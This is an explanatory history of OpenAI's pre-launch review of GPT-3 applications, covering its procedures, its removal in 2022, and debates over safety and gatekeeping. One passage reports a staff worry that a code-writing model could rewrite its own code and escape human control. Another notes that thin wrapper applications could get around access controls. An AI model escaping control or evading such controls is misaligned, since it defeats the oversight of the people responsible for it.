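# OpenAI's pre-launch review of GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2022

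## How the review worked and how it was removed

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an American company, trained it on about half a trillion words and released it in 2020. It was then the largest model of its kind, with 175 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and offered access through an API, an interface that lets developers send text to the model and get text back.

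From 2020 to 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application built on GPT-3 to the public. OpenAI called this pre-launch review "production review" in 2020 and "App Review" from March 2022, and presented it as a safeguard against misuse. Some critics thought it was too weak to prevent misuse, while others objected that it let one company decide which products could exist.

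In the post that launched the API on 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) described it as a general-purpose "text in, text out" tool for almost any task in English. A developer could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of the desired result. The same interface could therefore drive a search engine, a tutor or a spam operation, and OpenAI could not tell from a request for access which of these a developer would build.

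### Two permissions

OpenAI gave two separate permissions, which accounts of the period often treat as one. The first was to use the API at all. OpenAI launched the API as a private beta, open only to customers it considered qualified, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. Everyone else joined a waitlist. By 22 September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

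Developers who cleared the waitlist could write prompts, test the outputs and build a prototype. To release it, they also had to pass a pre-launch review, in which OpenAI examined the specific product. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021 but kept the review for about another year.

In *Exploring GPT-3*, an unofficial developer handbook that Packt published in August 2021, Steve Tingiris wrote that OpenAI counted an application as live once it served API outputs to more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues (section *Going live*). A private beta with six testers therefore needed approval. A developer who launched without approval risked losing the API key immediately and without warning, and possibly a permanent ban from the API.

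The rule applied to products that let other people generate text. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Who to contact for publishing?*, someone asked about clearing a film script written partly with GPT-3. Another user replied that OpenAI's safety team did not require approval for a person's own writing.

### One application's path through the review

Tingiris's running example was GPT Answers, a small program that answered users' questions using only a file the developer had supplied.

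On 18 September 2020, OpenAI updated its launch post with the questions its reviewers asked about each application. They asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. OpenAI singled out open-endedness as a key factor, using the term for applications that let users generate large amounts of text from prompts of their own choosing, with little to slow them down.

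GPT Answers does well on these questions. Users can type anything, but the replies stay within the answers file, so a spammer would get little out of it. Tingiris judged the program "Almost-always approvable" under OpenAI's guidelines, but warned that OpenAI decided every case individually and that the label did not guarantee approval. The handbook still covered changes that might improve the program's chances, starting with content filtering.

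Toby Shevlane noted in *Structured access* (2022), a paper on releasing AI models through controlled interfaces, that OpenAI was keen to stop developers from building open-ended text generators and chatbots. If visitors to a website can type any instruction and get back several pages of text, they can ask for a thousand fake product reviews as easily as for a birthday poem, and the developer can't know in advance which it will be. A chatbot that used the same model but answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. Developers could narrow an application in this way by wrapping each user's input in a fixed template of instructions and examples. Since the resulting prompts all passed through OpenAI's servers, the company could in theory notice if a developer later loosened the template.

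There was a wide range between these two cases. OpenAI listed constraints that could make a text generator safer, including a person in the loop, restrictions on who could use the product, output filters, length limits and a limited range of topics. Its published use-case guidelines, which developers were supposed to read before applying, sorted uses by how likely OpenAI was to approve them. In Shevlane's examples, extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, spam was forbidden, and OpenAI judged the writing of social media posts case by case. Most of the guidelines concerned safety and security, according to Tingiris, and OpenAI defined safety broadly to cover physical, psychological and social harm, including misinformation.

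The case-by-case rules could be very specific. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted one about summarizers. OpenAI sometimes approved them if they limited input to a paragraph, defined as 150 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text length), and used OpenAI's content filter to exclude unsafe output. The developer could not tell whether the limit applied to everything a user submitted or to each API call. If it applied to each call, a program could cut a long article into paragraphs and summarize them one at a time. The condition for chatbots was looser. They needed a clear business purpose or clear value to the user, according to a forum reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*.

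### The form and the decision

A developer with a finished product filled in an online form called the Pre-Launch Review Request. The developer gave contact details and a link to a LinkedIn profile, described the use case in no more than five lines, named the API features involved, and supplied a video of the application running, with at most two minutes for each feature. OpenAI wanted the video to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. For GPT Answers, that could mean a question the answers file did not cover or an abusive message, so that the reviewer could see whether the program declined to answer or made something up.

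OpenAI next asked about risk, starting with how many characters a user could type in and how many tokens the model could return. Developers who wanted more than the default limits had particular reason to include a few sample prompts. OpenAI also asked what sort of users the product had, such as businesses, research labs or academics, and on what terms it offered any free trial. The last questions on risk covered the developer's own precautions. OpenAI's suggested examples were rate limits, content filters, human checks, monitoring, the handling of personal data and a notice that the text came from an AI. The form also covered growth plans, because the review also helped OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing resources that a launch would need.

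OpenAI said it would typically respond within two business days by approving the application, asking for more information or, "in some cases", rejecting it, but some developers later remembered long delays. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer posting as jkane asked whether OpenAI cared how original or compelling a product was. An OpenAI employee answered that the review was mainly for safety, that a high-level summary of the system was enough, and that the team tried to give feedback with rejections so developers could change the product and get it approved.

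A reviewer thus started from the developer's own description and a short video. In *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps*, a post of 25 March 2021, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed every application and required safety measures such as rate limits, user verification or human oversight before launch. It said it also "red teamed" applications (probed them for weaknesses) and watched for signs of misuse afterwards. The post does not make clear how thoroughly OpenAI did any of this for an ordinary application.

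The same post gives the best picture of the scale. Nine months after the API's launch, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. If all of those words had come from the 300 applications, each would have averaged about 15 million a day. The true average was lower, because developers who were only experimenting also generated text, but it was still far more than a reviewer could have sampled by reading. The gap between the number of applications and the number of developers is weak evidence of how strict the review was, because many developers may never have applied and OpenAI did not give the number of requests or refusals.

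### What changed in November 2021

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) announced that it had removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting the same day. The company said this was possible because of progress on its safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter.

The second permission, OpenAI's review of applications before they went live, stayed in place. OpenAI mentioned it only in passing, as one of the things its safety work made possible, and some readers missed it. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) correctly reported that the waiting list would go but developers would still need approval for applications at production scale. IT Pro wrote in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* that it was unclear whether OpenAI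 would still review individual projects. It had asked the company but had no reply by publication.

The announcement that let any developer in a supported country try GPT-3 also tightened the content rules. OpenAI barred users from knowingly generating, or knowingly letting others generate, hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. Some of this was old policy, but OpenAI presented the ban on adult content, which exempted sex education and wellness, as new. It said its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses in such categories from acceptable ones, and that it intended to allow some of the acceptable uses as its filters improved. The new rules therefore excluded some products that might earlier have had a chance of approval.

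### The removal, step by step

The dates below depend on the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which is the company's own record and goes back to February 2021.

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | Made clear that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators |
| 12 March 2021 | Added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses |
| 4 August 2021 | Added information on code generation |
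| 15 November 2021 | Added content guidelines, revised the lists of approvable and disallowed uses, and renamed the use-case guidelines "usage guidelines" |
| 19 January 2022 | Simplified the guidelines on copywriting and on writing and editing articles |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganised the guidelines as "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | Grouped applications into categories, each with its own requirements |
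| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval if they complied with its policies |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications |
| 15 February 2023 | Merged its use-case and content policies into one set |

In 2021 OpenAI mostly added detail to the rules. In the first half of 2022 it replaced the Pre-Launch Review Request with a shorter App Review form, but developers still had to wait for an answer.

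On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for a review before launch. They could now launch as soon as they had submitted a form titled App Registration, though OpenAI still said that it reviewed products. The form required a description of about two sentences, a screen recording of under two minutes, and confirmation that the product complied with OpenAI's policy. Developers also had to confirm that they were sending end-user IDs, labels that tell one user's requests apart from another's. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers called the change "a sort of self-assessment". They welcomed the speed, though one worried about spending months on a product and discovering only after release that they had misread the rules.

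Fifteen days later, on 9 November 2022, OpenAI dropped registration too, so developers could release a GPT-3 application without telling the company. OpenAI would instead rely on automated and manual monitoring to find policy breaches. According to the notice a developer copied into *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company believed this would prevent misuse more effectively and cause less friction at the start.

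OpenAI has since reintroduced prior approval for some narrower groups. Under the policies in force since 20 November 2026, national security and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval in advance, as does any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application does not need approval merely because it runs on an OpenAI model.

### Why some accounts say March 2023

Press reports put the end of the review almost four months after the end of registration. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI opened API access to the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that "we've also removed our pre-launch review" (Gizmodo, 2023). TechCrunch treated the removal as a new decision, writing in *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* that OpenAI would remove its "current" process.

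The changelog's dates are very probably right. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, listed the removal among changes made after collecting customers' feedback "over the past six months". That period began around the start of September 2022, so it includes both the October and November steps. The spokesperson quoted by TechCrunch also used the past tense, and contrasted the new system with one in which developers waited in a queue for approval. Developers who complied with the policies had not needed to wait since 25 October. The App Registration form, which allowed developers to launch as soon as they submitted it, also fits the changelog.

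It looks as if OpenAI included an old change in a launch-day list and TechCrunch mistook it for a new one. OpenAI did not explain the gap in either the post or the changelog. Some part of the review may have lasted into the winter, but there is no sign of one in the forms or the changelog.

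## The safety case for the review, and the view that it was too weak

OpenAI's argument for the review began with the difficulty of foreseeing what people would build on its models, which it described in the questions and answers attached to its launch post. If the company published a model's weights (its parameters), anyone could copy them, and OpenAI could not take them back when a harmful use came to light. By keeping the model on its own servers, it could cut off a customer or forbid a type of application. OpenAI therefore thought it "inherently safer" to offer the models through an API and broaden access over time, an approach it later called iterative deployment. In the meantime, it would limit access to customers and uses it had approved.

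Most of that argument supports hosting the model, which a company can do without a review. It can monitor customers and cut off those who break the rules, which is how OpenAI has handled most applications since November 2022. A review adds a chance to intervene before anyone is harmed, when changes are also easier to make. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, including some at OpenAI, pointed out that banning a type of application after launch disrupts the customers who built on it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid such bans. A developer who hears an objection before launch only has to redesign a prototype.

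Safety was also only one of three reasons OpenAI gave for choosing an API. The others were that it needed the income and that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves. One employee told Shevlane that the API began around January 2020 as an internal research tool, and that staff soon noticed it might be good enough to sell. Hosting the model suited the business as well as the safety policy, so the decision to host is weak evidence of how much OpenAI cared about misuse. The review is somewhat better evidence, because it made it harder for paying customers to launch.

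### What went wrong with GPT-2

OpenAI had already tried a different method, which it called staged release. In 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it for disinformation or phishing emails. It demonstrated the model to a few news outlets, as Fortune (2025) recounted, and critics called the danger overblown or the affair a publicity stunt. OpenAI then published larger and larger versions over several months, watching for misuse after each release. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had felt confident publishing the full model because it had seen no significant misuse.

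This plan's obvious weakness was that OpenAI could learn only a limited amount about misuse of the large model by watching the small one. People can misuse a large model in ways that a small one isn't good enough for, which was why OpenAI had held the large one back. Each release was also permanent, and OpenAI did not control the timetable, because other groups published their own versions of GPT-2 within four to seven months, according to Shevlane.

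One OpenAI employee described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI could offer its largest model straight away and change the permitted uses later, since no user held a copy. The cost of training also made GPT-3 hard to replicate. It took over 100 times as much computing as GPT-2, and by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had published an open equivalent. The review depended on that lead, because a developer whom OpenAI turned down could have ignored the decision if a similar model had been free to download.

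Open-ended applications could also undermine the review, because approving one gave people OpenAI had never vetted access to everything the model could do. Shevlane's extreme example was an application that only passed prompts to GPT-3 and returned its output, which would let its users get around all the other controls.

Reviewing individual applications also changed which risks OpenAI considered. Its discussion of GPT-2 had centred on fake text spreading online, such as spam and social media bots. The guidelines for GPT-3 also treated medical diagnosis, extracting personal data and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky. Shevlane thought GPT-2 could probably have done many of the things they listed, and he explained the change by arguing that people pay attention to the risks they can do something about. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide when to publish a bigger model, so it had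 little reason to worry about the risks of a particular application, such as a summarizer.

### The general argument for structured access

In *Structured access*, Shevlane extended the case for the API to AI releases in general. He defined structured access as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system, meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving the safe ones available. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system.

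The argument depends on a model being both information and a tool. Someone who downloads the weights has the information and can copy or alter it at will. The developer can't release only the harmless part, because the same weights can write both poems and phishing emails. Microsoft tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot modelled on GPT-2 whose replies could be offensive. It published most of the system but left out the code that retrieves the replies. As Shevlane observed, users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the complete system. If people instead use a model remotely, as a tool, the developer can allow some uses and refuse others.

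Shevlane also connected the API to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time people understand what a technology does to society, it is usually too widespread to change. A company that hosts its model learns sooner what people are doing with it, and can still change the terms. Altman made much the same case at a public event in July 2021, when he called for "safe, iterative deployment, that is always under control", which developers could pull back.

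This approach has limits, some of which OpenAI's staff knew. Whether a text is harmful can depend on where it ends up, which the company may not see. The rules were also hard to write. One employee told Shevlane that it was fine for him to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but that OpenAI would not want someone to put it on a screen at a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. The employee said it was really hard to draft terms that allowed the first two uses and forbade the third. A review could deal with some of these cases individually, but only when there was an application to review.

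### Pesenti and the tweet generator

GPT-3 became famous in July 2020, when early users began posting what they had made with it. One program built with it, Thoughts, wrote a tweet from a single word. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, tried it with "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" and tweeted the results, calling GPT-3 "surprising and creative" but "unsafe due to harmful biases". *Incident 222* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, preserves the tweet and dates the incident to 18 July.

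Altman replied that he shared the concern. According to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias*, he said OpenAI had started with a closed beta partly to do safety reviews before GPT-3 went fully live. He also pointed to a new toxicity filter, which was on by default.

This answer was reasonable but incomplete. A reviewer could refuse a tweet generator, and OpenAI made clear in February 2021 that it did not permit them. But Thoughts was already producing these tweets in July 2020, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had reviewed the app.

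The example also fits poorly with OpenAI's argument about where the danger lay, which mainly concerned people who set out to misuse a general-purpose model. Thoughts, which turned a single word into a tweet, was about as constrained as a text generator can be, and Pesenti didn't have to trick it. The bigotry came from the model itself and could appear in an application that everyone was using as intended, so narrowing the application would have done little to prevent it. A reviewer could insist on a better output filter or reject the product, but could not fix the model.

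That September, other researchers, including some at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, raised the same problem. Their study of GPT-2 found that language models were prone to producing racist and sexist text. They told Vanian (2020), in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*, that the finding also applied to GPT-3. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that GPT-3 "presents serious risks" and that offering it through "gated API access is an effective preventative measure". OpenAI had launched the API less than four months earlier, so there can't have been much evidence yet that gated access was effective. Vanian noted that it was unclear whether developers were using the filters available to them.

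### The dispute inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's own safety staff had a more basic objection. They thought the company should not have been selling GPT-3 yet. The fullest account is in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). In its tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes a fundamental disagreement between Altman and a group around Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei's group left and founded a rival, Anthropic, which they announced in 2021. Elsewhere in the book, Hao reports that members of the group complained to the board about how Altman had handled GPT-3's release. They thought he had already made up his mind but let opponents believe they had a say until it was too late.

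According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, the safety team's worry about the API itself was that a model able to write good code might one day rewrite its own and escape human control. The team kept asking for tighter limits after the launch but was largely overruled.

A stricter review would not have answered this objection. OpenAI's reviewers could catch a spam tool by asking what a product was for and who would use it, but the answers couldn't show whether the underlying model was too dangerous to offer at all. Anyone who thought it was would have wanted OpenAI to release GPT-3 later, or to far fewer people. Hao sums up Amodei's position as wanting to speed up AI development while holding back its adoption, and the API greatly increased adoption.

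This account warrants some caution. The Nation (2025) noted that OpenAI withdrew an invitation for Hao to interview employees at its headquarters, so the account probably includes less of the company's side than it otherwise would have. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story of the split, and Hao writes that it emphasized its reputation as the more principled company. The feared loss of control over GPT-3 did not happen. In 2024 OpenAI still did not rate its most capable models as especially risky, though this was the company's assessment of its own models. The staff who wanted to wait seem to have been wrong about the danger from GPT-3, but they may still have been right to object to the habit of releasing first.

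Another worry about selling too early was competition. An OpenAI researcher told Shevlane that the team had delayed the GPT-3 paper by months and deliberately made it long and dull, to avoid drawing attention to how well large models worked. The API undid this within weeks, because people could now see for themselves. Connor Leahy, a researcher who studied such models, told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published", because it showed other laboratories that building bigger models worked. The figure is rhetorical, but if he was even roughly right, the review guarded against a smaller risk than the one the paper had already created.

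OpenAI's licensing deal with Microsoft was also in tension with its case for going slowly. In September 2020, three months into the beta, OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for its own products and services. Vanian reported that the deal gave Microsoft exclusive access to the underlying code. OpenAI had argued that it was safer to keep the model where it could withdraw access, but a partner that has the code is much harder to cut off than a customer with an API key.

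### Who needs approval in 2026

OpenAI still argues for releasing AI in steps, but it no longer concludes that every application needs approval. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, in which releasing each system helps make the next one safe. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting its safety history. He had a point about GPT-2, since OpenAI also released that model gradually to learn from each step.

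The reason for restricting access has changed more clearly. In 2020 OpenAI restricted everyone because it did not know what people would do. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI proposed limits for models that are "rigorously shown to pose severe risks to public safety or national security". A developer might then limit access through the API, or let the operators of critical infrastructure use the model early to strengthen their defences. The company compared this to the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until someone has fixed it. *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise raises the possibility of limiting some future models to "trusted users". Under this approach, access starts broad and OpenAI narrows it when it finds a serious danger, so safety depends much more on OpenAI's ability to find the danger in time.

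The usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 applies a similar idea to customers. It requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and it lets OpenAI grant a particular partner an exception to some other prohibitions after reviewing the partner's identity, plans, safeguards and commitments. The exception covers only that partner and that use. Approval is now mostly a way of allowing things the rules would otherwise forbid, whereas in 2020 a developer needed it even for something as harmless as a question-answering program.

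Credit illustrates the difference for an ordinary business. In early 2022, according to Shevlane, OpenAI's guidelines ruled out applications that dealt with people in high-stakes settings such as credit checks. A reviewer would have looked at any such product before launch. The 2026 policy forbids automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. A lender that keeps a person in charge of the decision can now launch without asking OpenAI, which may never look at the product unless something draws its attention.

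OpenAI still requires platforms that pass on direct access to its models to get approval, but no longer requires it of ordinary applications. This is close to the distinction its reviewers drew in 2020 between a constrained product and a bare wrapper around GPT-3. When people reach the models through a reseller, it is harder for OpenAI to see who they are and cut off the right ones.

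## The objection that the review was gatekeeping

Other critics worried more about how much OpenAI got to decide than about what it let through. They complained that the company chose who could study GPT-3, ruled out whole types of product, explained its rules badly and had a commercial interest in the outcome. These complaints need separate answers. Researchers complained most loudly about the waitlist, not the review.

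### Researchers without access

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded two AI companies, and Davis teaches computer science at the university. They wrote that OpenAI had put them off "indefinitely" despite repeated requests for access to GPT-3, while giving the media wide access, and called this "a serious breach of scientific ethics".

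Marcus and Davis tested the model anyway, through a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." When the prompt became a multiple-choice question about whether the mixture was dangerous, GPT-3 correctly answered that it was safe. A few examples can't show how often the model would make this kind of mistake, or how much depends on the wording. Marcus and Davis said relying on a colleague had limited them to a small sample.

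Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, was more impressed by GPT-3 but had the same problem. He used AI Dungeon, a game built on the model, to have it write a reply to philosophers' essays about it, and published only the best results. According to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*, he said that a serious assessment had to go through the API, with "many trials per task and no cherry-picking", and that most researchers lacked access.

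OpenAI did have an academic access programme, which VentureBeat mentioned in its report on the API's launch. In September 2020 OpenAI said that the programme already had tens of thousands of applicants, and that it was starting with a very limited number and giving priority to research on fairness and representation. The API was only ten weeks old when Marcus and Davis published their essay, so the delay is poor evidence that OpenAI was avoiding critics. One of the programme's first partners was the Allen Institute for AI, some of whose researchers publicly criticised GPT-3's toxic output that September.

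But OpenAI was also choosing which questions came first. Marcus and Davis wanted to test whether GPT-3 understood what it wrote, and research on fairness, though worth doing, would not show that. A company that sets the order of research on its own product influences what the public learns about it, even if its priorities are reasonable.

Ending the waitlist in November 2021 resolved most of this complaint. Researchers who only wanted to study the model's outputs had no application to launch, so they did not need a pre-launch review. By March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) could test some of Marcus and Davis's prompts. It also found that a question that had once produced varied nonsense now got the same sensible answer every time. Its title raises the suspicion that OpenAI was doctoring the results. The change may have been innocent, since OpenAI had said from the start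 that it was constantly upgrading the API, but outsiders could not inspect the model to check.

Marcus may have waited longer than most. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom OpenAI had given access to some of its tools, later wrote in *My Bet* that Marcus said the company refused to let Marcus use them and that he had to go through friends. OpenAI's current policy explicitly allows research, evaluation and benchmarking but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers still seem to need an invitation to probe a model for dangerous behaviour.

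### Banned types of product

The main argument against OpenAI's ban on tweet generators and its limits on chatbots is that the same text can be harmful in one product and harmless in another. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer pointed out that false statements by a character in a video game have no effect outside the game, and that violent talk there is part of the story. The developer also objected to a ban on "non-platonic" conversation and suspected that OpenAI only wanted to avoid bad publicity.

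Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied in the thread that the company was concerned a chatbot might give wrong information in a medical emergency, spread racist or sexist ideas, encourage self-harm or gambling, or incite violence. Another developer's team had seen a similar problem with a general-knowledge chatbot they built without a content filter. It gave good advice about where to go in Hawaii, but when the team asked whether a certain racist word was racist, it said no, and it kept saying no when they reworded the question. This example is a good argument for requiring a filter, but a weaker one for restricting the topics a filtered chatbot may discuss.

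### Project December

The best-known product to conflict with OpenAI's chatbot rules was Project December, a website by Jason Rohrer, an independent video game designer in California. *The Jessica Simulation*, Jason Fagone's 2021 feature for the San Francisco Chronicle, is the fullest account of its early history. Rohrer first built his chatbots on GPT-2. In the summer of 2020, a Twitter follower sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta, which Rohrer wasn't supposed to have. He connected his site to the new model and opened it to the public.

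A $5 account let customers talk to ready-made characters, including a friendly companion called Samantha, or create their own by writing a short introduction and a sample of the character's speech. Each bot expired after a set amount of conversation because Rohrer had to pay for the computing. Customers could make the model play almost anyone, so the site was about as open-ended as a chatbot could be.

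One customer was Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old Canadian writer whose fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of liver disease eight years before. In September 2020 he gave the site a few of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and talked to the resulting bot through the night. He knew it was a program, and it made bad mistakes, such as calling Jessica's sister "our daughter", but he still found it comforting. He went back to it occasionally over the next few months and thought it had eased his guilt at being alive. Jessica's sister Amanda doubted that this was a healthy way to cope, and asked whether a mourner would have to grieve again if the AI became unavailable.

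Fagone's article appeared in July 2021 and made the site famous. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) describes what happened next, based on Rohrer's interview with The Register, a technology news site. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Days after Fagone's article ran, OpenAI told him it was concerned that people could train the bots to be racist or overtly sexual. It said he could either dilute the project to prevent misuse or shut it down.

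In a CodeNewbie podcast interview recorded after he had received a warning but while he still had access, Rohrer said OpenAI wanted him to record all his customers' conversations and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of their privacy. OpenAI had also told him it was worried about people acting on a bot's advice, for example if a depressed person asked whether to commit suicide and the bot said yes, or if an undecided voter asked it whom to vote for. Rohrer accepted that the suicide example was serious but found the voting one silly. He told The Register that the idea of dangerous chatbots "seems laughable" and that his customers were consenting adults.

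Rohrer refused the terms, and on 1 September 2021 he tweeted that OpenAI had emailed him "Samantha's death sentence". Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down. On 11 September he warned other developers to stop using GPT-3, claiming that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported the claim, but it rests on Rohrer's word. OpenAI did not respond to The Register's request for comment, so the public account of the dispute comes mostly from him.

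OpenAI enforced its rules against Rohrer after his site had launched. He had started with someone else's login and served paying customers for about a year, which he said he managed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". His request for more capacity may have led OpenAI to examine the site, but there is no sign that he submitted it for pre-launch review. A reviewer would probably have asked for similar changes, so the case is better evidence of what OpenAI's rules forbade than of how the review worked.

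Rohrer had a reasonable case. His product had comforted an adult who understood what it was, and nobody had shown that it had hurt anyone. But a service that attracts bereaved people will probably attract some suicidal ones, and Rohrer could not normally see what the bots were telling them. His argument about privacy was also weaker than it sounded, because every message sent to a GPT-3 bot already passed through OpenAI's servers. Recording the conversations himself would have reduced his customers' privacy further, by creating another copy that another person could read.

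Some of OpenAI's defenders had other reasons for welcoming the decision. The Next Web's *I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021) complained that Rohrer talked about GPT-3 as if it were nearly sentient, which could mislead the public about AI in general, though it had no objection to people finding comfort in a chatbot. Rohrer did talk that way, but a better description of the product would have fixed that problem without closing the site.

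### Standards that were hard to read

For most developers, the more ordinary problem was having to build a product before they could find out whether OpenAI would allow it. Tingiris wrote in his handbook that going through the review was the only way to know. In the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, someone planning an app with fantasy violence asked for a private opinion first. The person who replied referred them to the guidelines and wondered whether fantasy violence counted as high-risk.

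The ban on social media generators caused similar confusion. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer asked whether the ban covered a writing assistant that, like Grammarly, suggests changes as people type. The answer was that such a tool probably respected the intent of the rule, because users had to supply the raw material. This reading was sensible, but a reviewer might have disagreed.

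Forum users asked OpenAI to publish examples of requests it had approved and refused. Rosie Campbell, who had recently joined the company to improve developers' experience of its safety processes, told them that safety was the main test. She added that the form contained no requirements and only helped the team identify risks. In the same thread as jkane's request, a developer complained that nobody could tell whether "grey area" meant that OpenAI would probably approve a product after looking at it or would almost certainly refuse it.

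The same developer thought some grey area was good, because each product's risks depended on its context. They had also noticed a possible way around the limits on summarizers: uploading a long text as a document and using the API's question-answering feature to summarize it. The best defence of vague standards is that developers can design around a precise rule, which also blocks harmless products that its writers did not foresee. Still, OpenAI could have published a few old decisions with the names removed, to show developers how it reasoned without binding it in later reviews.

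Simple rules caused less trouble. Harish asked in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* whether developers had to name the model they used, and was told they didn't, as long as users weren't misled into thinking a person had written the text.

The rules could also change while a developer was working. The person who started the chatbot thread wrote that their application had stopped being allowed halfway through development, which made GPT-3 risky to build on. OpenAI had said in 2020 that it would keep revising the categories as it gained experience, mainly to allow more uses and to draw finer distinctions. It repeated the hope of allowing "even more use cases over time" when it dropped the waitlist, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported. This was a sensible policy for OpenAI, but it hurt developers whose products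 were no longer allowed.

Developers had little recourse if OpenAI refused their applications. The OpenAI request form gave an email address but did not mention appeals. Campbell said developers could write to the team with clarifications or questions, and a reply in *Haven't received an email regarding the result* said that OpenAI always answered requests, whatever the outcome. Neither amounts to a review by someone who had not made the original decision. OpenAI's current policy lets users appeal if they think the company has enforced its rules wrongly.

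### Rules made by a seller

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 looks like a double standard. Anyone could ask ChatGPT about almost anything, yet OpenAI had spent much of the previous two years discouraging other companies from making open-ended chatbots. It had cut off Rohrer's chatbot only 15 months before the release.

The timing makes the charge less convincing. When OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval that October, it also adopted what it called an "outcomes-based approach", which suggests it was focusing more on what a product did than on what type of product it was. By the time ChatGPT came out, a competitor could have launched a GPT-3 chatbot without asking OpenAI, although the content rules still applied. The unequal treatment was mainly between what developers were allowed to launch in 2021 and what OpenAI itself launched in late 2022.

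Better safeguards explain part of that difference. OpenAI had the improved models and content filter it had cited when it ended the waitlist. It also held ChatGPT's conversations itself, so it did not depend on someone like Rohrer to monitor them. If OpenAI's main concern about chatbots was offensive output or deliberate misuse, it had some reason to think it could manage the risk better than before. But the risk remained. A week after the launch, Winters (2022) wrote in *The Playground is Open*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, that people had already shown the technology's perils as well as its promise.

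Safeguards are a much less convincing explanation for users' emotional well-being. OpenAI's list of chatbot risks had included distress and encouragement of self-harm, and suicide was one of the examples it gave Rohrer. Yet according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a voice feature introduced in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, inspired OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being. TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* found that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of emotional reliance on GPT-4o, a later model, but seemed to have no specific measures against it. OpenAI could hardly have solved this problem before launching ChatGPT if it had not yet studied it. On this point, OpenAI seems to have accepted a risk in its own product that it had treated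 as a reason to restrict other people's.

That does not show that OpenAI refused chatbots to keep the market for itself. While the review was in force, OpenAI made money from the API when other companies' products used it, so each refusal cost it potential income and its financial incentive was to approve too many applications. That incentive changed once OpenAI had a popular chatbot of its own, but by then it had stopped requiring advance approval for ordinary applications.

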